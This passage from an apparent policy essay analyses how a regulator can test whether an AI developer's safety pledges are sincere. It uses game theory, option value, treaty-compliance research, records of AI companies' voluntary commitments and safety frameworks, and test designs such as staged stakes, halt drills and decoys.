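Suppose also that harm grows with temptation, because the most profitable models to train are also the most dangerous. Let the harm from a breach be 2g, and let 100 be the most harm anyone could repair. A test is then safe only if g is at most 50.

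If V is 40, the test window runs from just above 40 to 50. At a temptation of 45, an insincere Larkfield would break its pledge, since it would gain 45 and lose 40. The harm would be 90, which others could repair, and the regulator would learn whether Larkfield was sincere. At 30, Larkfield would keep its pledge whether or not it was sincere, so the regulator would learn nothing. At 60, an insincere Larkfield would also break its pledge, but the harm would be 120, which could not be repaired.

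Now let V be 60. An insincere Larkfield would resist every temptation up to 60, and any larger temptation would cause harm above 120. The more valuable reputation therefore leaves no temptation that is both safe and revealing.

A relying party would normally be glad that Larkfield had more to lose, and with good reason, because the pledge is now credible for every temptation up to 60. But Larkfield's good behaviour in that range would be no evidence of what it would do at 200. A bond has the same effect. With V at 40 and a bond of 15, an insincere Larkfield would break its pledge only if it gained more than 55, which is already above the safe limit.

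Making a breach harder to detect is a poor way to reopen the window, because nobody can repair harm they don't know about. If the chance of detection were only one half, an insincere Larkfield with V at 60 would expect to lose 30, so a temptation of 45 would be enough to make it breach, but half of the breaches would go undetected.

The window may be narrower still if Larkfield looks ahead, because for an insincere company V includes the chance to betray the regulator's trust later for a bigger prize. If Larkfield expects a temptation of 500 next year, it has little reason to reveal its insincerity for 45 today. A safe test is therefore least likely to expose the promisors that a regulator most needs to expose, those waiting for a large and irreversible gain.

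Real numbers would be much harder to find, and greater temptation need not mean greater harm. Something very profitable but only slightly dangerous might tempt a developer, and a relying party that could arrange such a temptation would have a wider window for testing.

### How confident the relying party needs to be

If no safe test exists, the relying party has to decide on other evidence, and how much it needs depends on what is at stake. Let b be the benefit of relying on a promise that holds, and L the loss from relying on one that fails, both compared with not relying on it. If p is the probability that the promisor performs, relying is worthwhile when

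p × b > (1 − p) × L

Rearranging gives the reliance threshold:

p > L / (L + b)

The threshold is 50% when the loss equals the benefit and 99% when the loss is 99 times the benefit. Ayres and Klass would have courts assume 50% by default.

The regulator's odds on Larkfield start at 4 to 1. A confidence of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, so the regulator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 ÷ 4, or about 25, to reach it. Larkfield's offer to open its training records had a ratio of only 3. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would have a combined ratio of 27, which is just enough, but such evidence often isn't independent. A company that offers to open its records, invites inspectors and publishes its test results may have made one decision to look cooperative, and the regulator shouldn't count that decision three times.

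Reversibility affects L. If the regulator could discover a breach and repair most of the harm, L would be small and a modest level of confidence would be enough. For the worst irreversible harms, the threshold is very high. If the loss were 9,999 times the benefit, the regulator would need to be 99.99% confident, and the required ratio would be about 2,500. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers of open-weight models to set more cautious triggers in pre-release tests, because those developers lose most means of control once they release a model.

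The calculation treats the 80% as the chance of performance, although it measures only sincerity, and sincere promisors sometimes change their minds. Suppose 1 in 200 sincere developers would change their minds when the danger sign appeared, and no insincere developer would halt. The regulator would then have to be about 99.5% sure of Larkfield's sincerity to be 99% sure of its performance, and the ratio it needs would double to about 50. If 1 in 20 sincere developers would change their minds, the regulator could not be 99% sure of performance, because even certainty that Larkfield was sincere would leave it only 95% confident that Larkfield would halt.

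The error can also go the other way. If all sincere developers would halt, and 90% of insincere ones would too because of what they stood to lose, Larkfield's chance of halting would be 98% before the regulator gathered any evidence. A relying party that can't reach its threshold through evidence of sincerity may do better to change what the promisor has to lose.

The formula also assumes a single decision, with relying and not relying as the only choices. In practice, a relying party can often wait.

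### The value of keeping options open

An irreversible decision has a hidden drawback, because whoever makes it can't use what they learn later to change it. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by the economist Claude Henry in the same year developed this idea for environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wild land.

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out a simple version with two periods. A planner chooses how much of a tract of land to develop now and how much later, and nobody can restore developed land. The planner knows the benefits of developing now, but not those of the second period. If the planner will learn more before then, leaving the land alone is worth more than it would be without that learning, because both choices remain available. Fisher and Hanemann call this difference option value. A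 planner who ignores the chance to learn will develop too readily.

Their example is a wild relative of corn, found in a remote part of Mexico, that might be bred into a crop that grows back every year. Using partly hypothetical figures, they estimated an expected future benefit of $0.763 billion from preserving its habitat and $3.111 billion from developing the land. The option value of preserving it was still $328 million, so developing at once made sense only if the current benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by at least that much.

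Larkfield's regulator could face the same kind of choice if it considered relying on the pledge by disbanding its inspection team, which it could not rebuild. Disbanding the team would save 10 a year for two years if Larkfield keeps its pledge, and cost 30 a year if it doesn't. The reliance threshold is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and the regulator is 80% confident that Larkfield will keep its pledge, so disbanding the team appears to be the right choice.

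Disbanding the team now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, or 4 over the two years. If the regulator waited a year and learned nothing, it could still disband the team in the second year, for a gain of 2. But suppose it would learn for certain during the first year whether Larkfield was going to keep its pledge. There is an 80% chance that it would learn Larkfield was, in which case it would disband the team and save 10. Otherwise, it would keep the team and lose nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the option value is 8 − 2 = 6. Since disbanding the team now is worth only 4, the regulator should wait, even though its confidence in Larkfield is already above the threshold.

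Most evidence is weaker than that. Suppose the regulator would learn only whether Larkfield offers to open its training records. As before, 48 of the 80 sincere developers and 4 of the 20 insincere ones would make the offer. The regulator would disband its team only after an offer, so waiting is worth 0.48 × 10 − 0.04 × 30, or 3.6. That is better than waiting and learning nothing, but worse than acting at once, which is worth 4.

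The regulator learns nothing about Larkfield's sincerity from a quiet year, so waiting through one has zero option value and would only mean giving up a gain of 2.

### When learning requires taking the risk

Fisher and Hanemann assume that the planner can learn without developing the land, for example by paying botanists to study its plants. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) argues that this assumption may not hold for AI. If society can discover AI's harms only by using it, society learns nothing by waiting, and faster adoption may be better because problems are found sooner. Gans contrasts this with *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023), which finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time.

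Gans compares reversible and irreversible adoption of AI over two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it proves harmful, damage of 4. Without learning, adopting it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full adoption reveals the harm and society can then stop, the first period is worth 1 minus 4 times the chance of harm, and the second is worth 1 if no harm appears, so adoption is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. If society can't stop, it should adopt fully at once only if the chance of harm is below about 14%. Above that, it should start more slowly or not at all.

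Gans writes about the harms of a technology, but his argument also applies to the sincerity of a company. A relying party can learn about a doubtful promisor's sincerity by trusting it for a while. This experiment is reasonable if the relying party could reverse a breach, but reckless if it could not.

In some cases, a limited pilot offers a middle course between committing at once and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, compares these three choices. The pilot costs something but leaves the larger decision open. Larkfield's regulator could stop inspecting the company's smallest models and keep inspecting the rest. The regulator would learn how Larkfield behaves when little is at stake, though, as the test window shows, that may reveal little about how it would respond to larger temptations. The pilot would also have to stay small. According to the same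 study, which draws on earlier work, a staged decision counts as a real option only if the possible loss is limited and there is a genuine choice to make later.

### When waiting is irreversible too

Delay may also close off options, so the argument for keeping options open may not always favour caution. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as can the damage it is meant to prevent. Its example is investment in fishing fleets, which owners can't readily convert to another use. Similarly, a developer that halted for a year might permanently lose researchers and customers, even if the halt turned out to be unnecessary.

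Not relying on a promise may also leave the danger in place. Waiting preserves a choice only if nothing else removes it. If the regulator spends a year studying Larkfield while the company goes on training, the regulator keeps its options open but does not stop Larkfield from reaching the danger sign. A state that refuses to sign a weapons ban until it is sure of its neighbour may find that the neighbour has built the weapon in the meantime.

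Knowledge gained during a delay can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for safety research with a later pause of the same length. Early research protects more of the development that follows, but some of it may no longer apply to much stronger models. In one version of the paper's model, half of the knowledge is lost with each unit of progress in capability. Later research may be more productive because stronger models can help with it, but everything developed before then is unprotected. If research is equally productive at both times and none of it goes out of date, pausing early is better.

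Evidence about a promisor probably ages in a similar way. What the regulator learns about Larkfield this year may not be a good guide to the company in three years, when it could have new owners and a far more valuable model. That is a reason to gather the evidence close to the decision, but before Larkfield passes the danger sign.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo a release while anyone keeps a copy. However, outsiders can study a published model much more freely, and Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, made independent safety research on a near-frontier system possible. Waiting holds up that research, but a delay of a few months usually means losing only the benefits of those months. If a model could help to kill thousands of people, its developer should wait if it has some way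 of learning more in the meantime.

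## What a record of kept promises proves

A relying party that can't safely test a promise will usually look first at the promisor's record, because reading it carries no risk. The regulator learned nothing about Larkfield from a quiet year without temptation. If Larkfield had faced temptations and kept its word every time, its record would seem to be much better evidence, though how much better would depend on how large the temptations were.

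### Behaving well while the stakes are low

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must repeatedly decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Assurances don't help, because a dishonest person would give the same ones, so only actions can show reliability. Morris (2001), whose *Political Correctness* builds on this model, describes two kinds of adviser in Sobel's version. A good adviser always tells the truth, while a bad adviser, whose interests conflict with the listener's, sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

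The bad adviser tells the truth about small matters because lying about them would gain it little, and the listener would stop listening once the lie came out. A good adviser would have said the same things, so the listener goes on listening. Eventually a matter comes up in which one successful lie is worth more to the bad adviser than all its future influence. It is then in the adviser's interest to lie and, as Sobel puts it, "cash in".

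The same thing can happen with Larkfield. Suppose V, the value of continued trust, is 40, detection is certain, and there is no bond. Larkfield faces three temptations, with gains from breach of 10, 20 and 100. A sincere Larkfield would resist all three, and an insincere one would break its word only for a gain of more than 40.

| Round | Gain from breach | What an insincere Larkfield does | Regulator's confidence if Larkfield keeps its word |
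|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Keeps its word, because a breach would leave it 30 worse off | 80% |
| 2 | 20 | Keeps its word, because a breach would leave it 20 worse off | 80% |
| 3 | 100 | Breaks its word and ends up 60 better off | 100% |

Both kinds of developer behave alike in the first two rounds, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the regulator remains 80% confident. The regulator learns which kind it faces in the third round, but that is too late to act if the breach is irreversible.

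Good behaviour can also create the large temptation to break a promise. If the regulator responded to the first two rounds by inspecting Larkfield less, or a government gave the company more sensitive work, that trust would give Larkfield more to gain from a breach. A relying party can instead raise the stakes deliberately in small steps, to expose an insincere promisor sooner.

Sobel uses his theory to justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts, since people who want to be trusted provide accurate information and useful services in the meantime. A customer who gets ten years of good service from a supplier and one bad delivery may still have done well, but a regulator can't reason that way about a promise when a single breach could kill thousands of people.

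### How long an insincere promisor keeps up the act

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out how long imitation can last. They started from the economist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible rival in one town after another. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market and the rival will enter. Fighting in the second-to-last town is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. The chain therefore never fights, even though fighting early rivals might seem a good way to frighten off later ones.

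Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning it benefits from fighting. A "weak" chain would rather share, but sharing would reveal its weakness to every later rival, so it is prepared to fight. In their numerical example, a rival gains one half by entering unopposed and loses one half if the chain fights. Even if rivals see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong, they stay out as long as more than ten towns remain. They learn nothing about the chain in that time, because either type would have fought.

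In their model, a chain's record becomes evidence of strength only in the last few towns. Suppose 10 chains in every 100 are strong and 90 are weak. A long record before the last three towns leaves the chance that a chain is strong at 10%. If a rival enters with three towns left, all 10 strong chains fight but only 30 of the weak ones do, so a chain that fights has a 25% chance of being strong. If the next rival also enters, 10 of those 30 weak chains fight again, and the chance rises to 50%. In the last town, every remaining weak chain gives in.

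Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in the companion paper *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, showed that imitation can persist with even less doubt. The chain still has a reputation to protect if every rival knows it is weak but is unsure whether the others know. Similarly, an AI developer could keep acting sincere even if its regulator, customers and competitors all privately distrusted it.

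All of this depends on the promisor needing to be trusted in the future. Morris's adviser stops protecting its reputation in the final round, and Kreps and Wilson find that a promisor may stop earlier if it cares little about the future. In their model, if a market without a rival is worth three times the cost of a price war, a weak chain store will give in to the first rival when it values next year's profits at less than a quarter of this year's.

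A government that expects to lose the next election may be in its final round, and so may a company close to bankruptcy. A developer that expected its next model to put it beyond the reach of rivals and regulators would also be in its final round, however many years it had behaved well. Kreps and Wilson's rivals know how many towns remain, but a regulator may not know that a developer thinks its next model is the last one that matters.

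### What a record does reveal

A record of kept promises is still useful as evidence of competence, which a developer can't fake just by choosing to behave well. If Larkfield has run dozens of complicated evaluations on time and caught its own mistakes, it probably has people who know how to do this work, whatever its leaders intend. The regulator needs Larkfield to be competent as well as sincere.

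Keeping a promise can also build habits. A company that has already stopped a training run has a procedure for doing so and staff who know whom to call. It may also have hired people who took the pledge seriously and would resist breaking it. These make a halt easier even when leaders are wavering, although leaders with enough to gain can overrule their staff.

A record also shows whether a promisor will make small sacrifices to keep its word. Breaking an easy promise can be much stronger evidence of insincerity than keeping it is of sincerity. Suppose 5% of sincere developers would miss a self-imposed deadline, compared with 20% of insincere ones. The likelihood ratio for a missed deadline is 1/4, so if Larkfield missed one, the regulator's confidence in its sincerity would fall from 80% (odds of 4:1) to 50% (1:1). If Larkfield met the deadline, the ratio would be 95 ÷ 80, and the regulator's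 confidence would rise only from 80% to about 83%.

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the developer xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The account is based on the work of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. A large company needs few resources to write such a document. The delay might mean that xAI was disorganised rather than insincere, but neither explanation would reassure someone who had to rely on its other promises.

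### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Political scientists have argued over the same problem on a larger scale, with treaties. States comply with most of their treaties most of the time, and some scholars concluded that treaties work well without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states may be choosing treaties that require little of them. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Using a game-theoretic model and a review of arms-control, trade and environmental agreements, they argued that most treaties were shallow and that deeper ones would need stronger enforcement, because states would gain more by cheating.

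Their argument about which promises states make also applies to companies. Gallagher says that just before a Californian law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy it. She says this framework defined levels of risk but did not bind the company to particular safeguards. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. If she is right about the design, perfect compliance with the framework would be little evidence of how Anthropic would treat a harder promise.

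A record of compliance may also reflect which states sign. Suppose 90% of the states that sign a treaty behave as it requires, compared with 50% of those that don't sign. The treaty might have changed the signatories' behaviour, or states that were going to behave well anyway might have been more likely to sign.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein reanalysed Simmons's data with a statistical method meant to allow for influences on signing that researchers can't observe directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets.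 She found that the legal promise itself had little effect once she accounted for what had led states to make it.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint. They also argued that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions. They used matching to compare signatories with similar states that had not signed, and found that signing still made restrictions less likely.

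This exchange doesn't settle the question. Matching can only make states comparable on measured traits, and von Stein was worried about unmeasured ones. Her method is meant to account for those, but its results depend on assumptions that are hard to check. A broken promise about currency payments is also reversible and fairly visible, so even a clear answer might not apply to banned weapons.

The distinction between screening and constraining still matters to anyone relying on a treaty. If the treaty only screens, a state's decision to sign is evidence that it had its own reasons to comply. But those reasons may disappear when its government or its neighbours change, and the signature won't replace them. If the treaty also constrains, the promise gives the state a further reason to comply when it is tempted to breach.

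### The White House commitments

AI companies have built up a public record since 2023, when the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed about 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

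The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed a year later than the first group. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories already did, which would be screening of the kind von Stein described. They recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment.

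Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. Many earned full marks because they made no models that produce sound or images, so the promise required nothing of them. Every company also reported what its models could do, which helps sales.

The weakest result was for securing model weights. Apart from a disputed entry for Palantir, no company showed publicly that it met all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. Scoring Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in the other would produce that difference, and they do list Palantir among the 11 companies with zero but give it 100% in their table.

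A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have a good reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description could help a thief. Suppose half of all developers protect their weights well and 40% of those publish proof, while developers with poor security have no proof to publish. Of 100 developers, 20 would publish proof and 80 would stay silent, and 30 of the silent ones would have good security. The chance that a silent developer had good security would therefore be about 38%, compared with 50% for all developers.

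Public disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of child abuse. The companies also control what they publish, so the scores partly measure how well each one documents its good conduct.

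Sincere companies may also withhold the truth. Morris shows that an adviser with good motives may lie if the truth would make it look like a bad adviser, and that when advisers care enough about their reputations, the listener can learn nothing from either kind. Similarly, a sincere developer whose danger tests gave an ambiguous result might report a clear pass, as an insincere one would, if it expected the regulator to treat any admission of doubt as an excuse.

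Sometimes nobody can tell whether a company has kept a promise, even with the right documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the 12 published frameworks overall scores between 8% and 34%, and finds their wording so vague that outsiders often struggle to tell whether a company has met its commitments.

### When keeping a promise would delay a product

The more useful cases are those where a company had something to lose by keeping its word. Gallagher describes several from recent product launches. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as having high capability in cybersecurity. She argues that under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and it had meant those safeguards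 only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear.

In the same month, Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones.

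xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, it released a model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing computer code. A later xAI model scored 49%.

Gallagher writes as a critic of these companies, and in each case the company had an explanation. But every explanation was a reason to release the product, and nobody independent had the authority to rule on it beforehand. A relying party that waits for a company to admit a breach may wait a long time, because a company under pressure can reinterpret its promise more easily than it can openly break it.

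A company can also keep a spotless record of compliance by loosening its pledges. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at certain danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

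Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mainly public information and a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Five companies completed the survey, while Alibaba and the three that failed did not respond. These four may have lost some marks by not responding, so the grades have the same weakness as the White House scores. Axios also notes that several reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns.

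Mistral objected that the index penalises developers that publish their models' weights. It said that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a reasonable complaint about the grading, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He took the rise in participation as a sign that they care, though they may equally have taken part because they care about their grades.

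### Which occasions to count

When judging sincerity, a relying party should count only the occasions on which a breach would have paid. With no bond, that means occasions on which

g > d × V

where d is the detection chance as the promisor saw it at the time. The other occasions may still be evidence of competence.

Suppose Larkfield has kept 12 promises. If the regulator raised its odds that Larkfield is sincere by a fifth for each one, its confidence would climb from 80% to 97%. But with V at 40 and detection certain, an insincere Larkfield would also have kept 11 of them, because breaking any of those would have gained it less than 40. The twelfth was a promise to hold back a model until it had passed a safety review, when releasing it early would have gained Larkfield 60. Suppose 90% of sincere developers would have kept that promise, and so would 30% of insincere ones, because they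 were waiting for a bigger gain. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the regulator's confidence should be about 92%.

The regulator also has to know that Larkfield really kept its word. With a temptation of 20, breaking a promise benefits an insincere developer only if the detection chance is below 50%. If that chance is 40%, all 20 insincere developers in every 100 would break their word, but the regulator would catch only 8 of them. The other 12 would appear as clean as the 80 sincere developers, so a clean record would raise the regulator's confidence only to 87%. A lower detection chance would let more of them escape detection, and at 50% or more they would all keep their word, so under this temptation a clean record always less than doubles the odds that a developer is sincere.

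Evidence that comes to light later can be more informative. If the regulator obtained Larkfield's old training records and they showed that Larkfield had kept its commitment even when it expected to get away with a breach, the regulator could rule out those 12 hidden offenders. Internal documents sometimes surface, as Brockman's journal did, but usually too late to help the party that relied on the commitment.

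Few entries in the AI companies' public records meet this standard. Promises about labelling images don't count for companies that make no image models. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex does count, because adding safeguards would have lost OpenAI time, and it counts against the company unless its reading of the framework was honest. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 counts modestly in its favour, because it came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when carrying on as normal could have lost the company a good deal of trust. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was never tested, because the company withdrew it first.

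## Tests that stand in for the breach

A promisor's record seldom includes an occasion when it would have gained from a breach, so a party relying on the promise may want to create one. A substitute test tempts the promisor to break a promise, or has it carry out the promised act, without the irreversible harm. But making a test safe often removes part of what would make the real breach tempting.

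### Raising the stakes gradually

Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, summarise this model and a related one from Watson (2002). In both models, a good type could cooperate indefinitely with another good type, while a bad type will betray at some point. If the stakes start low enough and rise over time, two good partners can always reach lasting cooperation, however strongly they suspected each other at first.

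The stakes also have to rise slowly. Hua and Watson give the example of a manager who assigns a new employee increasingly important projects. A bad employee will shirk early if there is little to gain by waiting, but if the projects soon become much more important, the employee gains more by working hard now and shirking later.

The same reasoning gives a speed limit for Larkfield. Suppose an insincere Larkfield values a gain next year at 80% of the same gain this year, and suppose the only thing it would lose by breaching now is the chance to breach later. It will breach this year only if

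this year's gain > 0.8 × next year's gain

Each step will therefore expose an insincere Larkfield only if the temptation grows by less than 25% a year. At that pace, the regulator would need 11 annual steps to raise the temptation from 45 to 500. If Larkfield were more patient and valued next year's gain at 95% of this year's, the limit would be about 5% a year. Any income it earned from being trusted in the meantime would lower the limit further. The value of a leading AI model could easily grow faster than that.

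A single large step at the end makes all the earlier tests uninformative. Suppose the temptations are 40, 48 and 56 in successive years, and then 500. At 56, an insincere Larkfield compares 56 now with 0.8 × 500, or 400, for waiting a year, so it keeps its word. Even at 40, three years before the 500, waiting is worth 256. The regulator therefore learns nothing from the first three temptations, for the reason Sobel gave, even though the steps between them were within the speed limit.

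Many irreversible breaches inherently have a large last step. A developer can't publish a tenth of a model's weights as a test, and temptations above the test window aren't safe to offer at all. The regulator may also create a large last step unintentionally because, as Hua and Watson point out, a manager may want to change the plan partway through based on what the employee has done so far.

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested what people do when the stakes rise. They had 110 American students play 1,100 two-stage games, anonymously and never with the same partner twice. In each stage, each player chose between taking a sum for themselves and giving their partner three times as much. The sums for the two stages always added up to 10 points, but the split varied from game to game.

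When nine-tenths of the stakes were in the second stage, players gave 78% of the time in the first stage and 8% of the time in the second. So at least 70 in every 100 players gave when 1 point was at stake and took when 9 were. Across all the games in which both stages counted, both players gave in the first stage 232 times, and in only 26 of those did both give again in the second.

Some of the early giving was probably meant to persuade the partner to give when more was at stake. But the size of the stakes also seems to have mattered in itself. In the second stage, players gave 38% of the time when it held a tenth of the stakes and only 8% when it held nine-tenths, though in neither case could giving earn them anything later. A promisor that keeps small promises may therefore break a big one even if it never planned to.

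Pairs of players earned the most when the second stage was worth one and a half to two times the first. At one and a half times, each pair earned an average of 32.7 points, compared with about 25 when one stage held all the stakes. This favours starting small, but a regulator shouldn't treat that range as a safe rate of increase, because it maximised earnings, which don't measure how many betrayers the first stage exposed. The players were students who had promised nothing, and none of them took home more than $24.

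### Rehearsing the halt

A relying party can also ask for a rehearsal of the promised act. Larkfield might agree to let the regulator order it, once a year and without warning, to halt a real training run for two days. Developers save the state of a run as it goes, so Larkfield could resume from where it stopped and lose little except computer time.

During the drill, the regulator would watch who receives the order, whether that person has the authority to carry it out, and how long it takes for the last machine to stop. It would also check whether any part of the run had continued at another site. Announcing the date would spoil much of this, because Larkfield could have its best people standing by.

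Suppose the regulator is 80% confident that Larkfield is sincere. It thinks a sincere developer has a 70% chance of managing to halt in time, and that an insincere one wouldn't try. The chance that Larkfield will halt when the danger sign appears is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If a successful drill raises the 70% to 95%, that chance rises to 76%, a large gain for two days of lost training. But an insincere Larkfield would pass the drills too, because a two-day halt would do it little harm and refusing one would arouse suspicion. So no number of drills can raise the chance above 80%.

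A failed drill may be more useful than a successful one, since Larkfield can fix the fault before it matters. The failure may also be evidence of Larkfield's intentions. If the drill showed that Larkfield had no procedure for halting at all, that is the kind of missing preparation Ayres and Klass think a court should consider, although disorganised companies also fail to prepare.

The regulator could learn more from the drill by making it hurt Larkfield more. A month's halt just before a rival released a model would test Larkfield's willingness to stop as well as its ability. But everyone would still know when the run would resume. A real halt could last until somebody solved a safety problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, and staff and investors who would accept a month's halt might not accept that.

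### Offering a false temptation

A decoy looks like a real chance to break a promise but can do no harm. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has used undercover licence applications as decoys to test whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the states that issue licences alongside it, would let an illegitimate buyer obtain dangerous radioactive material. In a test it reported in 2007, GAO got a licence, and the regulators then tightened their checks.

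GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a second test. Officials closely examined two of GAO's three licence applications and refused them, but in the third case an official accepted GAO's assurances and GAO got the licence. Sellers then agreed to supply GAO with enough radioactive material to interest someone building a "dirty bomb", which uses explosives to scatter such material. Replying for the commission, White (2016) stressed that GAO had succeeded in only one case.

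One case shows that a dangerous gap exists, but two refusals are poor evidence that it is rare. If officials wrongly approved one application in five, they would still refuse three in a row about half the time. To be 95% sure that they wrongly approved fewer than one in a hundred, GAO would need about 300 refusals in a row, and the officials would have learned to spot its applications long before then.

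Regulators already had to visit unknown applicants before granting a licence. In response to the test, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) updated its guidance for these visits in 2019 to clarify who counts as unknown and to include questions about whether the applicant can keep the material secure. A draft rule that would have gone further failed when the commissioners split 2 to 2, and GAO still lists two of its three recommendations as open. The NRC says that GAO reported another undercover investigation in July 2022, intended to find out whether regulators had dealt with the earlier weaknesses.

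The officials who handled these applications had nothing to gain by approving them, so GAO was testing their care rather than their honesty. A decoy meant to test sincerity has to offer the promisor something it wants. For example, a police chief could arrange for an officer to find a wallet full of cash and see whether the officer hands it in.

Larkfield's regulator could have an outside laboratory falsely report that the danger sign had appeared in a harmless model. Larkfield would then have to choose between halting a valuable run and breaking its pledge. Because the model is harmless, the regulator could safely make the temptation far larger than it could if the danger were real.

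The test's value depends on whether Larkfield would recognise the decoy. Suppose every sincere developer would halt, while an insincere one would halt only if it recognised the decoy. If half of the insincere developers recognised it, the likelihood ratio for halting would be 2, and the regulator's confidence in Larkfield's sincerity would rise from 80% to 89%. If nine-tenths of them did, the regulator's confidence would rise only to about 82%. A false danger sign may be hard to keep secret, because a developer can compare the laboratory's report with its own test results.

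If Larkfield carried on training, that would not clearly show its commitment was insincere. The danger sign was false, and a sincere company that trusted its own tests might have worked that out. It would be unfair to punish a company for being right, or to judge a promisor by a temptation much stronger than any it was likely to meet, since almost anyone would give in to a strong enough temptation.

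Decoys can deter breaches as well as detect them, because an insincere promisor that can't tell a decoy from a real opportunity risks its reputation whenever it cheats. But deterrence may require many decoys. Suppose V, the value of continued trust, is 40, and a real breach would gain Larkfield 100 and go undetected. Larkfield would be deterred only if more than 71% of the danger signs were false. A sincere developer would then halt about five runs over false signs for every two it halted over real ones.

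Such a developer might well stop believing the laboratory, and could then ignore a real danger sign. This is the worst damage a decoy could do to trust, because the regulator needs Larkfield to take warnings seriously. Telling Larkfield in advance that it will face some decoys, without saying when, would make the tests fairer and discovering one less of a shock, but it would also make the company more suspicious. The danger is greater between states, because a government that discovered a decoy might take it for espionage or a provocation.

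### Moving the test ahead of the irreversible step

Sometimes the relying party can demand the evidence before it gives anything up. American drug regulation shows the risk of not doing so. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted some drugs accelerated approval on early evidence of benefit, in return for the manufacturer's promise to run confirmatory trials afterwards. The FDA can withdraw approval, but it can't undo the harm to patients who took a drug that turned out to be unsafe or who missed a better treatment.

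The US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Four had trials five to nearly twelve years late. The managed care journal AJMC (2025) reports that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

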